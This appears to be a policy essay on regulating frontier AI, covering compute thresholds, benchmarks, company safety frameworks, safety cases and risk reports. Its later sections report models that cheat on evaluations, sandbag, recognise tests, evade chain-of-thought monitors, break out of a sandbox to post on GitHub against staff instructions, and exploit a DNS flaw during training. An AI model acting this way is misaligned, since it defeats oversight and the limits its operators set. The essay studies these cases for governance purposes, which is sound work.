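The AI Act uses training compute to help decide which models its extra duties cover. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California set its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26 for its reporting requirements, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so that threshold lapsed for political reasons before technical change could make it obsolete.

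A threshold has the weakness of a prescriptive requirement, though it isn't itself a requirement. It specifies something easy to measure instead of what regulators care about. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, describe compute as only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are only a proxy for risk.

Training compute had worked reasonably well as a proxy because each new flagship model usually needed more of it than the one before. Then Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 was the more capable model. Epoch AI attributed the drop in compute to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the further training a model gets after its first long run on large amounts of text. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary,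 so this exception may not be the start of a trend.

A compute threshold can cover a company's older model but miss a newer, more capable one. In a hypothetical case, a company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its next model is better at difficult tasks but uses only 7 × 10^25, with 3 × 10^25 in a smaller first run and 4 × 10^25 in post-training. Both models are above the EU's threshold, but only the first is above California's. In California, the company must therefore publish a transparency report for the first model but not the second. Because of the first model, it is still a covered developer and must keep a framework.

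Better algorithms also weaken the link between compute and capability. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell threefold every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would need only 10^25 after about two years and a month. A model just below the EU's threshold would then be as capable as one just below California's had been at the start. Cheaper hardware, meanwhile, pushes more ordinary models over the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models while burdening ordinary ones.

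Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. When the Code of Practice came out in July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the 10^25 threshold captured every frontier model of the time and might change. The AI Act Service Desk's text still had the same figure on 27 July 2026. California's threshold is in the statute, so the legislature would have to change it, though from 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

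The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria listed on the Future of Life Institute's website include the number of parameters (the learned values inside the model), the quality or size of the data set, and the cost or duration of training. Several of these also measure size, so they could miss the same small but capable models that the threshold misses.

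A compute threshold remains useful as a first filter because a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. Schuett and colleagues point out that a developer above the threshold then has to carry out risk assessments, whose results determine any further duties. On this view, including a harmless model leads to one unnecessary assessment, while missing a dangerous one is worse because nobody may be obliged to assess it.

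### A clause tied to a benchmark

A clause that names a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, can go out of date even faster. In August 2024, OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects, with automated tests that decide whether a model's fix works. OpenAI produced it partly to track how far its models could act on their own, one of the risk categories in its safety policy. OpenAI dropped it eighteen months later, in February 2026.

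*SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty tests affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

Suppose a regulator had written in 2024 that a developer must add safeguards once its model solves 90% of SWE-bench Verified. The clause would still be in force and developers could still run the benchmark, but the clause would no longer separate the models that need safeguards from those that don't. The faulty tests could keep a very capable model's score at 84%, while a weaker model that remembered the answers could score above 90%.

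Eighteen months is one benchmark's lifetime and may not be typical. If it were, and each replacement took three years to bring into force, the benchmark clause would be out of date 86% of the time by the formula used earlier for process rules. If each replacement took one year, which is fast for most committees, the clause would still be out of date 49% of the time.

The Chinese *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhang and colleagues describe, uses benchmarks in a safer way. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published this voluntary document in July 2025. One of its "red lines", which a model must not cross, is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The framework prescribes evaluations using benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which test knowledge and skills in biology. If models reach the top of both benchmarks, or learn the answers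 in training, the red line still makes sense and only the evidence needs replacing. However, a developer could still treat a low score on the named benchmarks as proof that its model hasn't crossed the line, long after the scores are no longer very informative.

### Goals that the developer can rewrite

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the steps the company will take when a model comes close to having one. Most of the wording is goal-based, and each company writes the goals it has to meet.

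*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

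The scores measure how well the documents match the researchers' idea of a good framework. All six researchers were at SaferAI at the time, and the criteria come from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos, one of the six, and others. The study assessed the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and a company may do more or less in practice than it commits to in its framework. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them.

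Many of the commitments are too vague for an outsider to verify. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, typically because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what qualifies. Most used phrases like "may consider" for decisions such as pausing development.

Two companies also weakened their wording while the study was under way. In February 2025 xAI committed to testing its safeguards with outside experts and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In August it wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement, and it no longer promised outside tests. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave the example of doubling the pace of progress from 2020–2024 rates in version 2 of its framework, but refers only to "historical rates" in version 3.

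The change in Google DeepMind's wording matters because the earlier version had a fixed baseline, the 2020–2024 rate of progress. If that rate had doubled by 2026, the model would have reached the threshold. Under the new wording, the company could count the faster recent years as part of history and find much less acceleration. Neither version names a technique, so both would still apply if companies changed how they train models, but only the earlier one lets an outsider work out when the company has reached the threshold.

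Some of these revisions may be improvements. A company can learn that a threshold was badly chosen, or simplify its public document while tightening its internal procedures. Stelling and colleagues write that without a changelog or an explanation, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy started as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company released version 3, which removed the commitments to pause unilaterally, and published extensive reasons for the change. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier version had already allowed Anthropic to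 lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

The wording of the original promise was very durable because it applied to any architecture and any training method. No change of technique forced Anthropic to amend it, but the company changed its mind about what it should do while others kept going. A carmaker can't drop a goal from UL 4600 on its own in this way, because a panel controls the text and the carmaker would have to persuade the other members.

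Defenders of flexible frameworks argue that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If finding a dangerous ability would oblige a company to stop work, its staff have a reason to test less thoroughly or treat a borderline result as safe. A softer commitment might produce more honest reports. This is plausible, but it assumes that someone outside the company reads the reports and can act on them.

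Laws now require companies to disclose some changes to their goals. A company that has signed the EU Code must explain each revision in a changelog and show the new version to the AI Office. California requires a company that makes a material change to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Companies can still choose a weaker goal under either rule, although in the EU the result must satisfy Article 55.

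### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues accept that wording must change as knowledge does. They propose that legislators begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely oversee how companies comply, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. The regime would add specific rules as good practice emerges.

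Their main reason is that the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new. One specific rule they discuss is a law requiring companies to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The technique was standard when they wrote. A law requiring it would have rewarded companies for continuing to use it and given them no reason to invent something better.

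They examined nine safety practices separately and concluded that legislators could already write rules, rather than principles, for some of them, such as which categories of information companies must report. The incident deadlines in the EU Code and the American laws fit this conclusion. But they recommended that controls on training data stay abstract, because researchers don't yet know all the ways a data set can make a model dangerous, and standards bodies may lack both the expertise and access to the data.

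The framework scores give some support to choosing between prescriptive rules and principles clause by clause. The twelve companies' best practices combined score 74% on protecting a model from theft but 40% on preventing misuse of a released model, and 75% on governance, such as board oversight and audits, but 39% on analysing risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow security and governance methods from older industries but may have to invent methods for measuring AI risk. If so, a legislator could reasonably prescribe a risk officer and an internal audit now, and set only a principle for measuring risk. Most companies haven't adopted even the borrowed practices. The median governance score was 20%, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

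Markus Anderljung, this proposal's second author, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter, according to the European Commission. The proposal's similarity to the EU's rules is therefore not independent confirmation that it works. But the Code does show that lawmakers can put something like the proposal's first stage into practice.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and write that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of them fails. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that the few companies at the frontier are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty. Their assumption about incentives supports both rules and principles. Companies have commercial reasons to spend too little on safety, so it could be unwise to trust them to interpret a principle, but they could also look for loopholes in a rule.

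The most important assumption is that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues consider judging "significantly easier", and in many fields it is. A building inspector who couldn't design a bridge may still be able to find the mistake in someone else's calculations, partly because the inspector can see all the calculations and knows what a correct one looks like.

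### Enforcing a vague duty

Critics of principles argue that a frontier AI regulator has neither advantage. Suppose a company reports that its model can't help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, and submits test results in which the model gave useless answers. The model might lack the knowledge, the testers might have asked badly, or the model might have performed below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A regulator who has never tested such a model would find it hard to tell these cases apart, and the company chose which tests to run.

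A duty to keep risks "acceptable" gives this regulator little to enforce. To penalise the company, the regulator would have to show that the risk was unacceptable, and the company could reply that it had met its own published criteria. Under a specific rule, such as one requiring at least two independent teams to test the model for biological risks, the regulator would only have to count the teams. Schuett and colleagues concede that principles provide less certainty and cost more to enforce.

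California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company can break a promise to arrange outside testing, but not a statement that it "may" do so. The law therefore rewards vague frameworks, unless regulators or the public penalise vagueness in some other way. The fine is also small for the large developers covered by the law, which have revenue of more than $500 million a year, so the maximum for each violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

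Audits would help only if the auditor has a firm standard to check against. Anthropic's earlier policy called for outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". If the yearly audits under Illinois's SB 315 are limited in the same way, an auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework without judging whether the framework was adequate. The auditors of the Nimrod safety case could likewise have found every section in place without judging whether the case was sound.

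Another option is to have private bodies write the detailed rules and check compliance. California's SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would have allowed the state to designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some legal protection if their models caused harm. These organisations could revise their standards faster than a legislature can. But they would compete for developers' business, as New Zealand's private building certifiers did, so how well the system worked would depend on how strictly the state supervised them.

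Defenders of the principles-first approach can answer that its critics overlook the oversight that comes with it. Schuett and colleagues combine principles with investigative powers, outside evaluators and possibly regulators based permanently in the companies' offices, so that the regulator wouldn't have to rely on test results the company selected. The EU has some of this oversight. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, demand access to models and order recalls, but only since 2 August 2026. It is too early to know how the Commission will use those powers or whether "adequate" and "acceptable" will hold up in a dispute. California relies more on publication, incident reports and fines, and a company there can comply with much less contact with officials.

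Schuett and colleagues don't say exactly when practice is mature enough for rules, so companies that benefit from vague duties could keep arguing that it is too early. American nuclear regulation, which they cite, went in the other direction. It began with specific rules written by in-house experts, and regulators later modified them with a more principle-based approach. They could start with specific rules because they employed people who could write them, whereas frontier AI regulators would have to hire such people first.

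## Whether safety cases can carry a frontier AI standard

A regulator that can't yet write detailed rules for frontier AI could require each developer to justify the safety of its own model, as UL 4600 does for vehicles. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly proposes that companies building the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to train or release, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. A company could use the explanation to guide its own decisions or to satisfy a regulator.

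The idea has supporters in government and industry. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies frontier models, made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In an institute report, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but they also list open questions about the method.

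Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that developers typically use. A developer can argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability (an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability (a control argument), or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (an alignment argument). For a weak model, the inability argument is the simplest, because the developer doesn't have to predict how the model will behave.

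### From a claim to a margin

In this invented example, a developer claims that its new model can't enable someone without hacking experience to break into a hospital's computer network. The developer can't test this on a real hospital, so it asks security experts how long the whole break-in would take a skilled attacker. They estimate 40 hours.

Engineers then write proxy tasks that stand in for parts of the real attack, such as getting from one computer to another on a test network. They time skilled people on each task to measure its length in hours of human work. The model completes half of the four-hour tasks but fails all 20 of the 40-hour tasks.

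The margin is the gap between what the model can do and what the attack requires, here a factor of ten. The developer needs it because its testers may have missed a better way to prompt the model, and users may connect the model to tools the testers didn't have.

A reviewer could question whether these results support the claim. By the calculation used for the shuttles, 20 failures out of 20 are consistent with a success rate of up to 14%. A novice might also divide the attack into ten four-hour pieces. If the novice could tell which pieces had failed and retry them, a model that succeeds at each piece half the time would need about 20 attempts to finish the job, and the tenfold margin would offer little protection. The developer therefore has to argue that the attack can't be divided this way, or that a novice couldn't recognise a failed piece.

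Feakins and colleagues found that a published template for a cyber inability case gave evidence for the claim that the system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

The parts of the hospital case expire at different times.

| Change | What still stands | What the developer must redo |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model | Claim, 40-hour estimate, proxy tasks | Results and margin |
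| Users get software that lets the same model work for days | Claim, estimate, tasks | Results and margin |
| Solutions to the tasks get into the training data | Claim, estimate | Tasks, results and margin |
| A new toolkit cuts the attack to eight hours of skilled work | Claim, tasks, results | Estimate, and the margin, which falls to a factor of two |
| A model completes the 40-hour tasks | Estimate, tasks | The whole argument |

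Stelling and colleagues argue that a company may need stronger safeguards when outside threats change, even if its model doesn't. The row about the toolkit is an example of this.

Frontier AI differs most from driving in the last row. Better driving software makes it easier to support a claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians, but as a model becomes more capable, an inability claim becomes harder to support and eventually false. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A developer couldn't make the hospital claim about such a model. OpenAI relied instead on protections against harmful use and on evidence that Astra respects the limits it is given.

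A requirement to submit a safety case could stay valid for many years while the central claim in each case holds for only a few model releases.

### How the evidence has expired

The research organisation METR measures the ability of frontier models by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). It detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same test setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

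| Scoring of attempts in which the model cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If the hospital case depended on a result like this, it would have a margin of about 3.5 under the standard method and no margin under the other two.

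The standard method of giving no credit for cheating makes sense for measuring useful work, since a customer doesn't want a program that cheats. It is less suitable for a cyber inability case, because a model that exploits a bug in its test environment has shown some of the skill that the developer claims it lacks.

METR also had few difficult tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. A model that failed all five, trying each once, could still have a success rate of up to 45% on tasks of that length.

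METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. The conclusion may be right, but METR's own test contributed little to it. METR based it on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied.

A test can also be less informative if the model recognises it. Researchers reported in 2025 that signs of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one OpenAI training run. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 2% of tests, testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 4.9%. At 20.6% they would measure about 4%, and at 90% only 0.5%.

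On these assumptions, the increase to 20.6% hides about a fifth of the problem, and a reasonable margin could cover that. More would be hidden if the model mainly recognised the tests for the worst behaviour, which may be the most artificial. Researchers also can't count cases where the model recognises a test but shows no visible sign of it.

METR observed substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, but was still somewhat reassured because the model's bad behaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean test result could then mean either that a model is safer or that it hides its bad behaviour better.

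Developers can try to tell these apart by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. But OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught.

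OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The two findings may be related. If the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, a model that revealed less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

A change in design could remove this kind of evidence. Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra alarmed them. These models run the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more of their reasoning before they write anything. The experts worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read how a model reasons.

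Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. A prescriptive standard could require models to reason in readable text, which would preserve the evidence but block looped designs even if researchers found another way to inspect them. A goal-based standard could instead require developers to show that reviewers can detect deliberate misbehaviour at a stated rate. It would allow new designs and inspection methods, but someone would have to judge whether those methods work.

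Evidence can also expire when people use a model differently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model for tasks that run for hours or days. During one benchmark task, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier.

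OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured failures like this. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. It then restored limited access. The old tests may have been adequate for models that gave up early, but OpenAI could learn little from them about a model that kept trying.

### What a vehicle's safety case has to work with

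The developer of a driverless vehicle can decide where it will drive and make the safety case for those conditions. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and its users connect it to tools that the developer has never seen. The nearest equivalent to a limited operating domain is a training environment, where the developer controls what the model can reach. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that responsible developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

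Even this boundary can fail. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training exploited a flaw in the settings of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, and got limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Vehicle developers can also count crashes and near misses. The shuttle company could treat three missed pedestrians as proof that its claim was wrong, but nobody would accept waiting for engineered epidemics to test a claim about biological weapons. Stelling and colleagues observe that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global.

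Britain has used safety cases for nuclear reactors since 1965, although serious reactor accidents are also rare. But nuclear engineers can combine the failure rates of pumps and valves into an estimate of the whole plant's accident risk. AI developers can count sandbox escapes and other small incidents, but nobody knows how to convert these counts into the probability of a catastrophe.

Finally, a vehicle developer can compare its product with a careful human driver. For an AI model, the closest comparison is what a person could do without it. Testers could measure whether novices get further in a simulated attack with the model than with a search engine. This would show how much danger the model adds, but not how much is acceptable.

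Feakins and colleagues think even the list of hazards is unsettled. One influential proposal for frontier safety cases covers only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard only when it could do that much damage, and who should decide that.

They also point out that the usual calculation, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, fails if the harm is human extinction. The severity is then effectively infinite, so any probability above zero gives an infinite risk. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The principle works well for a chemical plant, but if the possible harm is extinction, almost any precaution would be worth its cost, so somebody would still have to set a limit.

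### Updating the case as the model changes

Researchers who work on dynamic safety cases want developers to deal with evidence that goes out of date by updating the case continuously instead of writing it once. Each claim would have a measurement and a threshold, like the safety performance indicators in UL 4600. When the developer changed the model, gave it new tools or recorded an incident, software would flag the affected claims and rerun the tests that support them.

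AI developers can collect test evidence faster than carmakers. The shuttle company needed 300 days to collect 3 million encounters, while an AI developer can run many copies of a model at once and finish thousands of tests overnight. The developer could also set an expiry date for each result. In the hospital example, if the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, the tenfold margin would disappear in about 13 months. To keep at least a threefold margin, the developer would have to retest within seven months.

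OpenAI researchers can already stop a model from producing further output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家. The company also wants a plan for pausing all affected training runs as soon as a new finding might invalidate their safety case.

Software that reruns a test may not detect that the test no longer measures the right thing. A system built around METR's standard scoring would have recorded a time horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol without flagging a problem. METR found the problem by examining how the model got its answers.

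Developers can also set thresholds for the tests and suspend a claim when cheating or test awareness rises too high. OpenAI recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and block further progress above a set level, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This helps as long as testers can detect the cheating or awareness, but a model that became better at hiding both would pass the checks more easily.

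Frequent updates also complicate outside review. If a developer revises its case every week, a reviewer's approval applies only to the version they read. A standard would have to state which changes require a new review. A small change to a model's tools can matter more than a new version of the model.

### The older safety literature

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of problem: a lack of scientific consensus, conflicts with established risk management, and failures to carry out what people already agree on. METR's unstable measurement is a scientific problem. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York are more concerned with the conflict with established practice.

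Critics object that developers write frontier safety cases too late. A company tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes that the model is safe to release. Aircraft manufacturers also test their products, for example by checking how engines withstand bird strikes. But manufacturers base their argument that an aircraft is safe on engineering decisions made throughout its development, not only on test results.

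The York researchers want a safety case to begin before training. For example, a developer might remove material about biological and chemical weapons from the training data. Before approving a new architecture, managers might consider whether it would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

In one example safety case, the main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The developer has to address two dangerous events that could occur, in which the model helps someone build a weapon or pretends to share its developer's aims. For each, the developer presents evidence about the measures it took during development, at deployment and afterwards.

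A safety case based on the record of what a developer removed from the training data would be less vulnerable to test awareness, because a model that behaves well only in tests can't change that record. But the record is indirect evidence, since a model might still work out the missing information from what remains, and somebody would have to test for that.

Evidence about development also goes out of date when the methods it describes do. The researchers' example of reducing weapons risk relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback, followed by deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. If developers stopped using these techniques, they would need a new argument about the remaining risk, much as carmakers did when they moved from written code to trained components.

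The researchers also warn against turning frontier safety arguments into hard standards, because a safety case should fit its context. Older practice supports them less clearly on this point. SW01 limited the arguments that air traffic providers could use, and the US rules for small aeroplanes rely on a list of accepted methods. A regulator could publish accepted forms of inability argument in the same way, provided it withdrew them when the tests behind them stopped working.

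Advocates justify frontier safety cases partly by pointing to their use in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. The critics' strongest point is that if AI developers copy the name but leave out the work those industries do during development, that experience is not a reason to trust the result.

### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that AI developers publish a report of the important evidence about their current and near-future catastrophic risks, instead of a safety case. The report would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It wouldn't have to state a level of risk.

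Greenblatt, who wrote the proposal, argues that writing a safety case requires researchers to defend a conclusion. He thinks the pressure would be worse at an AI company, which probably wouldn't stop if its researchers couldn't make a good case. Researchers writing a risk report could also be pressured to play down bad news, but their job would at least be to present the strongest evidence on both sides. He doesn't expect companies to write serious safety cases for the risks that worry him most.

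The main objection is about the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce and companies control most of it, a safety case lets critics say that the company has failed to show its model is safe. A risk report might only let them say that nobody has found compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue.

Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, and would include an attempted safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. But he doubts that a poor safety case would lead anyone to stop a company. His doubt is as much a prediction about politics as a criticism of safety cases, and it depends on who has the power to act on a bad one. A comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* makes a similar point. The choice between risk reports and safety cases looks different if somebody evaluates the cases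 and can stop a company's work when safety is in doubt.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt's criticism describes "paper safety", the bureaucratic exercise that safety engineers have long complained about. Their reply defends safety cases as the best practitioners use them, but Greenblatt is predicting how companies under commercial pressure would use them. The Nimrod safety case supports his worry, because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

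One advantage of risk reports is that they can cover internal use before a model's release. Developers tend to prepare safety cases for releases, but staff may use a model long before the public does. According to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the announcement. A safety case prepared only for the release would not have covered those weeks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all call for reports on the risks of internal use.

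A regulator that has to approve or refuse a training run needs a claim it can reject, and a safety case provides one. People who want to know how dangerous a company's work has become may learn more from a risk report.

### OpenAI's rule for training runs

On 28 September 2026, eight days after the DNS incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that score well.

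OpenAI's documentation requirement is a little weaker than a requirement for safety cases. OpenAI wants the documentation to reach that standard eventually, but calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

The guidelines do include several firm procedures, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation must cover training for alignment, containment and live monitoring. A colleague then looks for weaknesses and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Senior research and safety leaders review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

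An auditor could easily check most of these procedures, for example by confirming that the dissent report exists or by using a log to see whether an unanswered alert paused the run. It would be much harder to judge whether the containment is good enough for a particular model. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes, and leave out both internal use and public release.

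By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to release. The company said these requirements slow its releases. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, with oversight by a board committee. Stelling and colleagues had criticised company frameworks for wording like "may".

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed a limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

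This is a goal-based requirement with a numerical trigger, and the trigger has the same weakness as a compute threshold. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published scores for its own models, but outsiders can't verify them because it produced them with internal code. The proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

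### Who could review a case

The review arrangements on offer differ in how much the reviewer can see and how free the reviewer is to report it.

| Reviewer | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague who writes the dissent report | Inside the company | Depends on the company for a career |
| Senior leaders with a veto | Inside the company | Answer for the company's commercial results as well as its safety |
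| An outside evaluator under contract | Whatever the company provides | The company may control what the evaluator can publish |
| An outside reviewer based inside the company | Ideally the same as an employee's | Staff may share less with someone who will report it |
| A government body | Whatever the law allows | Needs staff who can judge the tests |

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows both the value and the limits of a contracted evaluator. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought and to a version without safeguards, and told it about internal incidents. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR said it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. OpenAI could still legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR warned the public not to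 rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR also thinks a traditional test before release can't establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring. To find out, a reviewer would need deep access to the company's internal systems. This is a reason to prefer reviewers who work inside the company during training. According to Wallstreetcn, OpenAI announced in September that it would let outside organisations assess the safety of its models during training and development.

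Greenblatt goes further and would like an independent team, with publicly known members, to work inside the company and write the risk report. Other outside groups would review the report, ask for more information and say publicly whether the company had removed anything important before publication. He suggests choosing groups with a range of views, which should help because different reviewers notice different faults, as with older safety cases.

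Unlike the others, a government reviewer could have the legal power to refuse. It would also have to decide which hazards a case must cover, as Feakins and colleagues point out, or each developer would choose its own. Government staff would not need to design every test, but they would have to recognise a result like METR's, where three ways of scoring the same attempts gave three different answers.

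An authority could have auditors check that the dissent report, the veto records and the retests exist, and have specialists with their own test tasks judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The auditors' part would probably be more predictable, as with the wheel brakes. The specialists should choose which evidence to read, because an inability case may depend on a single test that a representative sample, like the one Edge Case took for Aurora, could miss.

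Greenblatt suggests that reviewers might have to sign contracts not to take money from any AI company for the next five years. This would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because AI companies are their main employers and customers.
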